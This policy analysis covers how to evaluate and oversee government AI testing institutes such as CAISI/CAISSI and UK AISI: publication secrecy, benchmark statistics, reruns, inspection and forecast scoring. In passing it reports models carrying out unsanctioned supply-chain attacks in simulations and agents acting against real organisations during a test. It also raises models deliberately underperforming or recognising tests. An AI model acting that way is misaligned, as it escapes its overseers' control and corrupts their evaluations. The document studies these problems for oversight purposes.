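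### Studying successes as well

A fault found in a failed report didn't necessarily cause the failure. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100 reports turned out to be wrong. Investigators read those 10, find that 8 relied on a single source, and recommend that analysts always find a second one. But 72 of the 90 sound reports also relied on a single source, so the practice was equally common in both groups.

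| | Single source | Several sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed reports | 8 | 2 |
| Sound reports | 72 | 18 |
| Share that failed | 10% | 10% |

Relying on a single source doesn't explain these failures, because single-source reports failed no more often than the others. The investigators couldn't have learned this from the failures alone, which would have looked the same even if the sound reports had been quite different. If only 18 of the 90 sound reports had used a single source, 31% of single-source reports would have failed, compared with 3% of the rest, and the recommendation would be a good one. If 81 had, the failure rates would be 9% and 18%, and single-source reports would have been safer.

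Looking only at successes causes the same problem. The list of 54 cases didn't include the leads that wasted the FBI's time or the attacks the programmes missed, so nobody could use it to calculate how often the programmes helped.

A review can avoid both errors by choosing its reports as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a failure, and list all the reports from the chosen period and subjects.
2. Take every failed report and a random sample of the sound ones.
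3. Remove anything that reveals the outcome, mix the reports together, and give them to reviewers with a written list of faults to look for.
4. Compare how often each fault appears in the two groups.

The third step reduces outcome bias, but it can't work for a case as famous as Iraq because every reviewer knows the outcome. In such cases, it helps to include reports by the same analysts on less famous subjects.

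The sample of sound reports can be small. If reviewers in the example read 30 of the 90 and found that 24 used a single source, they would estimate that 80% of the sound reports did, with a margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough to show that single-source reports are common among the sound ones too. Having only 10 failures is a bigger limitation, because so few cases can reveal only large differences between failures and sound reports. An agency may have to combine failures from several years.

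The sound reports should also cover subjects about as difficult as those in the failed ones. Otherwise, relying on a single source may look harmful only because it is common in reports on closed countries such as North Korea, where analysts probably make more mistakes anyway.

Both inquiries into the Iraq intelligence failure also examined other cases. Butler's panel looked at Libya and the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, where British intelligence had done well. The Silberman-Robb commission looked at al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and found that its biological weapons work was further along than the agencies had thought. A panel might have told analysts to be less alarmed about weapons programmes if it had studied only Iraq, or more alarmed if it had studied only al-Qaeda. But neither panel chose its cases at random, so neither could say how common the faults it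 found were in the agencies' ordinary reports.

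## What AI institutes now keep secret

A government AI institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. It reports the results to other parts of government and to the developer, which can fix problems before release. Sometimes it also tells the public. Britain's institute, UK AISI, says it studied more than 30 models in its first two years. The American equivalent, CAISI, is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Associated Press, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

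UK AISI publishes many of its results on named models. CAISI published some of its own until mid-2026, but its assessments now go mostly to officials and developers. Some of the withheld material is classified, so an evaluator needs a clearance to read it. The rest may only be unpublished, in which case an evaluator would just need permission to read it, and officials could release it without declassifying anything.

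### How CAISI stopped publishing assessments

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the centre CAISI. Its new tasks included leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support testing in classified environments", and evaluators from across government may take part. Developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

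CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The notice doesn't list them, so even before the halt, outsiders couldn't work out what share CAISI had published. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

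Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge and gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily, and under its terms the order cannot be used to require a licence.

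The order tells officials to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it's unclear who decides that. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, reads the order as leaving this to the NSA's director. The wording doesn't clearly support him, because the decision it gives the director seems to be about the threshold, not about sharing the assessments. If Budd is right, the head of an intelligence agency controls whether researchers see the results.

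A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The order itself contains no such instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials were worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, so the pause may partly reflect a contest over who tests models.

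On 30 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which his office printed in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's involvement and asks that CAISI work alongside it. Budd belongs to the president's party, so his request is hard to dismiss as partisan.

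The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. If the pause was meant to last only until officials had implemented the order, this would have been a natural time to end it.

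The halt was apparently still in place on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its safety findings. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI also had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI, so the public still has no official explanation of what the halt covers or when it will end.

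### What CAISSI still publishes

The Associated Press's statement that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October, CAISSI released ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests. They advise developers, for example, to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, but such guidance doesn't disclose how any particular model behaved.

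CAISSI's methods can also reach the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which it developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best ones about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. These are Scale's findings, and the government has not published its own conclusions about the same models, if it has any.

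The last model assessment that CAISI published alone before the halt seems to be its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which was out by early May. But a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out around 23 July, six weeks after the reported instruction to stop. According to UK AISI's summary, it found that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models in cyber capability. Perhaps the halt didn't apply to joint work, or officials made an exception.

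Both assessments found that a Chinese model lagged behind its American rivals. These findings may well be true, but an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI has a reason to welcome them. If officials release assessments of foreign models and hold back those of American ones, the public will learn only about the weaknesses of foreign models.

The table shows who could see what in early December 2026.

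| Material | Status | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US cyber benchmark | Classified | Cleared officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| US voluntary testing framework | Final but unreleased | Officials and, presumably, participating companies |
| CAISSI's assessments of American models | Unpublished since June, and some may be classified | Officials and, presumably, the developer |
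| CAISSI's guidance | Public | Anyone |
| UK AISI's results on named models | Many are public | Anyone, for the published ones |
| UK AISI's full set of tests | Partly unpublished | UK AISI and whoever it chooses |

### What UK AISI publishes and withholds

UK AISI has kept publishing throughout this period. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. UK AISI has also volunteered information about its own failures, which few intelligence agencies do. It disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done this.

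UK AISI made its most detailed recent disclosure on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, probably the time of its fastest run.

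Readers can judge how far to trust this result because UK AISI also published the test's weaknesses. In the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI warns that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public uses. No human defenders were watching the network, and one of Windows' standard protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models appear to be inside the network from the start, which made the task easier than UK AISI had intended.

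UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a general rule for what it withholds, but its reports give some clues. Some figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover only what it calls "representative subsets" of its tasks, so outsiders have to trust that the subsets are representative. It also evidently keeps some evaluations internal and may later publish only a summary. In July 2026, for example, it mentioned internal evaluations from 2025, which had found that models anyone can download lagged six to ten months behind the best ones in cyber capability.

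UK AISI wrote in its December post that the two models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This most likely refers to the limits of the test, not to results kept secret. UK AISI had just called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and it also noted that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

The public also sees little of what UK AISI achieves with developers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims that the institute helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. An outsider would need the test results from before and after each fix to check this claim.

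### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on a dangerous capability could help an attacker. It might reveal which model is best at breaking into networks or describe a technique that still works. A high score for an unreleased model also shows thieves and foreign governments that the model is worth stealing.

The American benchmark may need more protection than a university's. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a realistic test could include unpatched software flaws that the agency has found. Publishing such a test would reveal those flaws.

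Testers also have to hide their questions from developers, because a model can learn the answers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model can solve 40% of tasks it hasn't seen. If the institute publishes 30 of the tasks and the developer trains the model until it solves them all, the model will solve those 30 and 28 of the other 70. Its score will rise from 40% to 58%, although it is no better at tasks it hasn't seen. Max Fenkell of Scale AI similarly told FedScoop that governments need their own tests that models have never seen.

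A secret threshold might also stop a developer from training a model to score just below it. This is a weak argument for secrecy in the American framework, because a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to take part.

Finally, developers may share more if they trust the government to keep it secret. They are handing over unreleased models that lack safeguards, and the order offers them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. A company might refuse the test if it expected its model's worst behaviour to be made public.

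### The objections

Secrecy also keeps results from people who could use them to protect themselves. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the simulated network's security design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Most of the businesses it was addressing have no one who could read a classified report. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The centre belongs to GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so an intelligence agency's involvement doesn't by itself require secrecy.

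Hiding results makes the least sense for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because attackers can test them themselves. Budd praised CAISI's earlier work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models for helping American businesses avoid them.

Publication also exposes an institute's mistakes. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap between the two countries was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index in which the gap had stayed fairly steady, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. In July UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. All three estimates may be sound, since CAISI also tested mathematics, science and other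 skills, but outsiders could compare them only because they were public.

Political interference is harder to notice when findings aren't published. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but if someone had, the public would have no earlier version to compare it with.

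Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The American benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't show whether a model leaked medical records. Toh also argues that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the assessments behind such an order are secret, the company's customers and competitors can't tell whether the order was justified.

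The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

Much of this disagreement depends on what exactly an institute would publish.

| Information | Risk of publishing it | Value to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many models the institute tested, and how many problems developers fixed | Very low | Shows how much the institute does |
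| The overall result for a named model | Low if the model is already available, higher if it isn't | Helps businesses and other users to prepare |
| The test questions | Developers can train models on them | Lets researchers check the test |
| A working method of attack | High until someone fixes the flaw | Low, since the institute can tell the affected companies privately |

Security is a strong reason to keep attack methods and most test questions secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold overall results on models already in use, which the reported halt also covers. It is hardly a reason to withhold simple counts. CAISI published one in May, when it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

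## Applying standards and inspections to AI institutes

Someone with access to an AI institute's unpublished reports could grade them much as ODNI grades intelligence products. ICD 203 applies only to US intelligence agencies, so it binds the NSA but not CAISI or UK AISI. ODNI lets each agency write supplementary standards for its own mission, so the NSA could add standards for AI tests without a new directive.

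### Adapting the nine standards

| Standard | Does it fit? | What a report on a model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sourcing | Needs changing | Give the exact model version, its safeguards, the tools it had and the test conditions |
| 2. Uncertainty | Needs changing | Give the number of tasks and runs, the margin of error, and how hard the testers pushed the model |
| 3. Distinguishing | Fits | Keep measured scores apart from conclusions about what the model could do in the real world |
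| 4. Alternatives | Needs changing | Consider whether the model underperformed, recognised the test or had seen the tasks in training, and whether the setup was faulty |
| 5. Relevance | Fits | Explain what the result means for the people who might act on it |
| 6. Logic | Fits | Put the main finding first, support it, and acknowledge contrary results |
| 7. Consistency | Fits | Compare the result with earlier tests and with other institutes' findings |
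| 8. Accuracy | Needs changing | State the finding precisely enough for another team to test it |
| 9. Visuals | Irrelevant | Nothing, since these reports nearly always have charts, and a misleading chart can lose marks under logic |

The uncertainty standard needs the most work, because a failed test proves much less than a successful one. If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, that proves it can. If it fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all 20 attempts more than a third of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers may also have given the model too little time or poor tools. A report concluding that a model can't do something should therefore explain how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

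People can also easily confuse a model's score on one set of tasks with its ability on all tasks of that kind. NIST's guidance AI 800-3, as Executive Gov describes it, separates the two. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 60%, but as an estimate for similar tasks, 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The alternatives standard has to cover the possibility that a model behaves differently because someone is testing it, a problem weather forecasters don't have. Testers can check for underperformance by briefly training the model on solved examples of similar tasks. If its score then rises from 20% to 60%, either it learned quickly from the examples or it had been performing below its ability. In both cases, the 20% score was a poor guide to what an attacker could get the model to do.

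### Grading the DeepSeek report

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good test of the adapted standards. CAISI (2026) ran the Chinese model on nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that it was about eight months behind its American rivals.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. The chance that a model solves a task is

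*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

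Using ODNI's marks from 0 to 3, a grader could reasonably score the report like this.

| Standard | Mark | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing | 3 | Gives the hardware, settings, tools and computing budgets |
| Uncertainty | 1 | Gives margins of error for the combined scores, but not for the eight-month lag, and no results with larger budgets |
| Distinguishing | 2 | Flags a cyber score that CAISI partly estimated, but doesn't explain how far the lag depends on CAISI's assumptions |
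| Alternatives | 1 | Addresses setup errors, but not underperformance or test recognition |
| Relevance | 1 | Compares costs, but doesn't discuss what the lag means for officials or companies |
| Logic | 3 | Leads with the main finding and reports DeepSeek's conflicting results |
| Consistency | 2 | Places the model in a trend, but doesn't compare the lag with independent estimates |
| Total out of 21 | 13 | |

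The finding is also precise enough for someone else to check, so it would score well on accuracy. Graders often disagree, and another might easily give three points more or fewer.

The missing margin of error for the lag matters most, because the lag is the figure people remember. DeepSeek V4 Pro's combined score has a margin of 28 points. If the American frontier climbed from about 800 to 1,260 in eight months, it gained about 58 points a month, so 28 points equals only about half a month of progress. But this includes only the statistical error in the score, and the choice of benchmarks can make a much bigger difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models only two months old.

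The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 varied widely across CAISI's nine benchmarks. DeepSeek beat Opus on four of them and trailed by one point on a fifth and by five on a sixth. Nearly all of its disadvantage came from the other three, where it trailed by 14 to 17 points. Those three were the cyber benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have mostly not seen, and PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs from one programming language to another.

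CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make the Chinese model look bad. But another sensible selection might have produced a noticeably shorter lag. The model may have seen the public tasks in training, or it may be worse at the skills that the three hard benchmarks test. Testers could write new mathematics problems as difficult as the public ones and check whether the model scores lower on them.

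Under ICD 203, agencies should also tell customers about significant disagreements among agencies. An official who received both CAISI's figure and UK AISI's estimate of a shorter lag in cyber skills would need someone to explain that the two institutes measured different things.

### A draft standard for measuring uplift

Benchmarks like these measure what a model can do by itself. For chemical and biological weapons, officials also need to know how much a model helps a person. FedScoop defines this "uplift" as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. A model could answer chemistry questions well and still be of little use to a novice who can't follow the answers in a laboratory.

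On 24 November 2026 NIST opened a draft on the subject to public comment until 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, in its title because a September executive order told agencies to use that term instead of AI (National Law Review, *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program*, 2026). CAISSI's new name also uses the term.

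An earlier NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Smith (2026) writes in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that benchmarks are also poorly suited to tests in which people work with a model. Uplift studies therefore need their own guidance.

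A grader could use the November draft as the current methods standard for uplift studies and ask testers to explain any departure from it. Since NIST may still change the text, the grader shouldn't mark testers down for a departure with a good reason. Studies finished before the draft came out also shouldn't lose marks for not following it.

Uplift studies especially need the adapted uncertainty standard because they usually have few participants. Suppose testers give 80 novices a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. Half can use the model, and the other half can use only a search engine. With the model, 12 of 40 succeed, compared with 6 of 40 without it. The model appears to double a novice's chance of success, but the difference is 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18, so the true uplift could be zero or more than 30 points. A report that gave only the doubling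 should get a 0 for uncertainty.

### Running the test again

A second team can often rerun a test of an AI model, so an evaluator can check the findings directly instead of inferring from the quality of the report whether they would hold up. This is a big advantage over judging intelligence work, since nobody can return to 2002 and ask a second team to assess Iraq's weapons without knowing what investigators later found.

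CAISI did a small rerun itself, reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to check that it had set up the model correctly. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, so outsiders could repeat much of CAISI's assessment, except the private tests. For a classified test, the second team would need security clearances. The rerun could go as follows.

1. An inspector picks a past test at random and takes the model version, settings and scoring rules from the first team's files.
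2. The second team repeats the test without knowing the first team's result.
3. It then tries the model on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty.
4. Someone outside both teams investigates any difference too large to be chance.

Suppose the first team reported that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks. If the second team gets about 60 on the same tasks but only 45 on 100 new ones, the 15-point gap is just larger than the 14-point margin of error. The new tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen the old ones in training. If the second team gets 45 on the original tasks, more likely explanations are that the first team made a mistake, used different settings or altered the result.

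Rerunning a test can't show that it measured the right thing. A model that deliberately underperformed for the first team may do so again for the second, and both teams will rely on the same faulty answer key if nobody has checked it. It helps if the second team also designs its own test.

The American and British institutes are well suited to act as second teams for each other. NIST lists a joint test of a model before its release, but teams that plan a test together can make the same mistakes, so the institutes would sometimes need to work separately. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a network of government evaluators that has agreed on some key practices. Its ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Shared practices make results easier to compare, though few of these governments could expect access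 to a classified American benchmark.

### What limits a rerun

The tested model may no longer be available, because developers update and withdraw models. Two versions with the same name can also behave differently. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules, covers part of this problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance advises organisations to preserve a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. A testing agreement could extend this to ordinary evaluations by requiring the developer to keep the tested version for a year.

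A rerun can also be misleading if the model's safeguards have changed. If a model solves 60% of cyber tasks with reduced safeguards, and the released version refuses half of the tasks, a second team testing the released version will measure about 30%. Neither team has made a mistake, but a careless reader would conclude that the first had exaggerated.

Even the same version of a model won't behave identically every time. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This variation is manageable when a model succeeds in half of its runs. But if it did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a second team that tried 1,000 more would still have a 37% chance of never seeing it. The log of the original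 run is therefore better evidence of rare behaviour than a rerun.

Some tests are much cheaper to repeat than others. Ten more runs of GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's simulated company network would cost about $4,300, but building a second network to check the first would cost far more. Uplift studies are expensive to repeat because the original novices have already learned how to do the task, so each repeat needs new participants.

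A second team may also have too little time. If the first takes 25 of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, the second will have five. It could finish after the release, but its result would come too late to affect who gets the model first.

### Who can inspect

Rerunning a test checks the finding, but it takes an inspection to learn why officials withheld the finding or whether someone asked for softer wording.

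| Body | Who can inspect it | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department's inspector general, GAO and congressional committees | White House records are harder to obtain |
| The NSA's benchmarking | The inspectors general of the NSA and the Pentagon, the congressional intelligence committees and, with less access, GAO | Most findings would stay classified |
| UK AISI | The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, and parliamentary committees | The auditors judge value for money, not the merits of a policy, and ministers can withhold secret material from most committees |

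CAISSI should be the easiest of the three to inspect, because it belongs to a civilian department and much of its work isn't classified. The inspector general could ask for the instruction that stopped its public reports and for any drafts that were ready at the time. But staff report informally to a White House office, which makes inspection harder because informal requests may leave few records in the department.

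Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press. Such questions are much weaker than an inspection, because the officials who answer them decide what to include. A committee that wanted more could subpoena the documents and interview the staff.

The order does little to help inspectors. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that it gives GAO no role, requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and leaves no way to obtain the benchmark or its results through freedom of information requests. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review the records.

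The point about GAO is weaker than it sounds, because GAO's powers come from Congress and the order can't remove them. IT Law Wiki's *Intelligence Community Standards* notes that intelligence agencies have had a directive on GAO's access to their information since 2011. The NSA could still resist by arguing that its benchmark reveals how it breaks into foreign networks. The lack of an unclassified summary may matter more in practice, because members of Congress outside the intelligence committees are unlikely to request an audit of a programme they know almost nothing about.

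UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the National Audit Office can examine its spending and the House of Commons committee for that department can question its leaders. The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, whose cyber centre helped review the design of a UK AISI test. If UK AISI and GCHQ did more secret work together, each overseer might see only part of it unless the committees agreed in advance who would examine joint projects.

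Inspectors of an AI institute would often have better evidence than those who investigated Central Command. Testing software can record every step a model takes, so inspectors could compare a report's conclusions with the logs as well as with earlier drafts. If one in five of CAISI's reports misstated a result, an inspector who checked ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one misstatement.

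### The NSA's standard and its verdict

Inspections usually come after a decision, but the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants an outside check beforehand. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. She argues that if nobody outside validates the decision, no one with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

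The Treasury and CISA help to develop the benchmark, so the NSA doesn't control every part of the process. But the director's decision matters most for models near the threshold. Suppose a model must solve half of 100 tasks to be covered, and a new one solves 47. With a margin of error of about 10 points, the director could defend either verdict, or order another test and see whether the score rises. The NSA also has an interest in the verdict, because participating developers let the government examine covered models early. Nobody has shown that this interest has influenced a verdict, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

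Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. She names four: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would assess the evaluations, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way through its FedRAMP programme.

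These centres have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. A commercial testing company might hesitate to give a bad result to a developer that could hire it again.

Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but she considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts and the necessary facilities. Her argument is stronger on cost than on time. If the agencies need 20 days and the assessor needs 15 more, they will exceed the 30-day limit unless they work in parallel. A longer process could also discourage developers, who take part voluntarily.

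The bigger problem is that the Defense Department funds these centres, and the NSA they would assess is part of that department. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they would make the work easier. But a centre that depends on the department for its next contract may be reluctant to tell the NSA's director that a verdict was wrong, just as a commercial tester may be reluctant to offend a developer.

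The centres would probably still catch honest mistakes, such as a faulty answer key or a model run with the wrong settings. They would be less reliable against pressure from above. Congress could reduce this weakness by having a department other than Defense choose and pay the assessor, and by requiring that any disagreement with the NSA go to the intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general. The government could also publish how often the assessor disagreed, such as on 3 verdicts out of 20, without revealing anything about the benchmark's contents.

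In their October guidance, the NSA, NIST and CISA advise AI developers to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their controls, so the NSA would have trouble objecting to the principle.

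## Applying forecast scores, warnings and surveys to AI institutes

When an AI institute reports that a model solved 60 out of 100 tasks, a second team can check the result by rerunning the test. But the institute also tells officials what models will soon be able to do. An evaluator can check those predictions only by scoring them against what happens, as with intelligence forecasts.

### What an institute could forecast

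AI institutes make at least three kinds of statement that an evaluator could score after some rewording. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Vague version | Version that an evaluator could score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability trend | Models can complete longer cyber tasks every few months | There is a 70% chance that by 30 June 2027 a model will solve at least 80% of a fixed set of 40-hour tasks |
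| Threshold by a date | This test should hold for a long time | There is an 85% chance that no model released before 1 July 2027 will solve the test in any of ten runs |
| Safeguard | The safeguards look strong | There is a 90% chance that five expert testers, with 40 hours each, will find no general way past the safeguards |

The last forecast specifies the testers and their hours because nobody can check whether a safeguard held against everyone. A criminal who gets past a safeguard has no reason to announce it, so a year without public reports of failure is little evidence that it held. The institute also needs to test the version that the developer releases. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI couldn't properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so any forecast it made about them would have been based on tests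 of an earlier setup.

### UK AISI's estimates of cyber progress

UK AISI measures cyber progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. It estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how quickly the estimated rate of progress changed. A length that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ *d*) in a year.

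| Date | Estimated doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| May 2026 | No new estimate, but two new models had substantially exceeded both trends | Unknown |

Over two years, task length would grow from 16 minutes to about two hours at the slower of the first two estimated rates, and to about nine hours at the faster one.

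UK AISI has twice estimated the rate of progress. Each estimate describes the models that existed at the time, and doesn't give a probability that the trend will continue. A critic could call the estimates two wrong forecasts, but UK AISI wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction".

The stated uncertainty also concerns the past. When UK AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. Using this range to forecast growth would probably have been overconfident, since the next two models were well above the trend.

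UK AISI could turn the trend into forecasts by giving probabilities for several thresholds. For example, it might have given a 90% chance that the best model would reach 30 minutes by a certain date, a 60% chance of one hour and a 25% chance of two hours. If the best model reached 70 minutes by then, the Brier score would be about 0.08.

The forecasts would also need a rule for what happens when the test becomes too easy, because they could become impossible to score just when progress was fastest. Only six tasks in the set take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a task length.

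Some of UK AISI's other statements are harder to score. In December it wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post. A slowdown in 2027 wouldn't contradict this, because the evidence might appear after December. UK AISI's July estimate that open models trail the best ones by four to seven months is easier to turn into a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in mid-November 2026, so if the gap stays the same, a model that anyone can download should match it between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. UK AISI could put a probability on that now.

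### The forecast about Zero Energy

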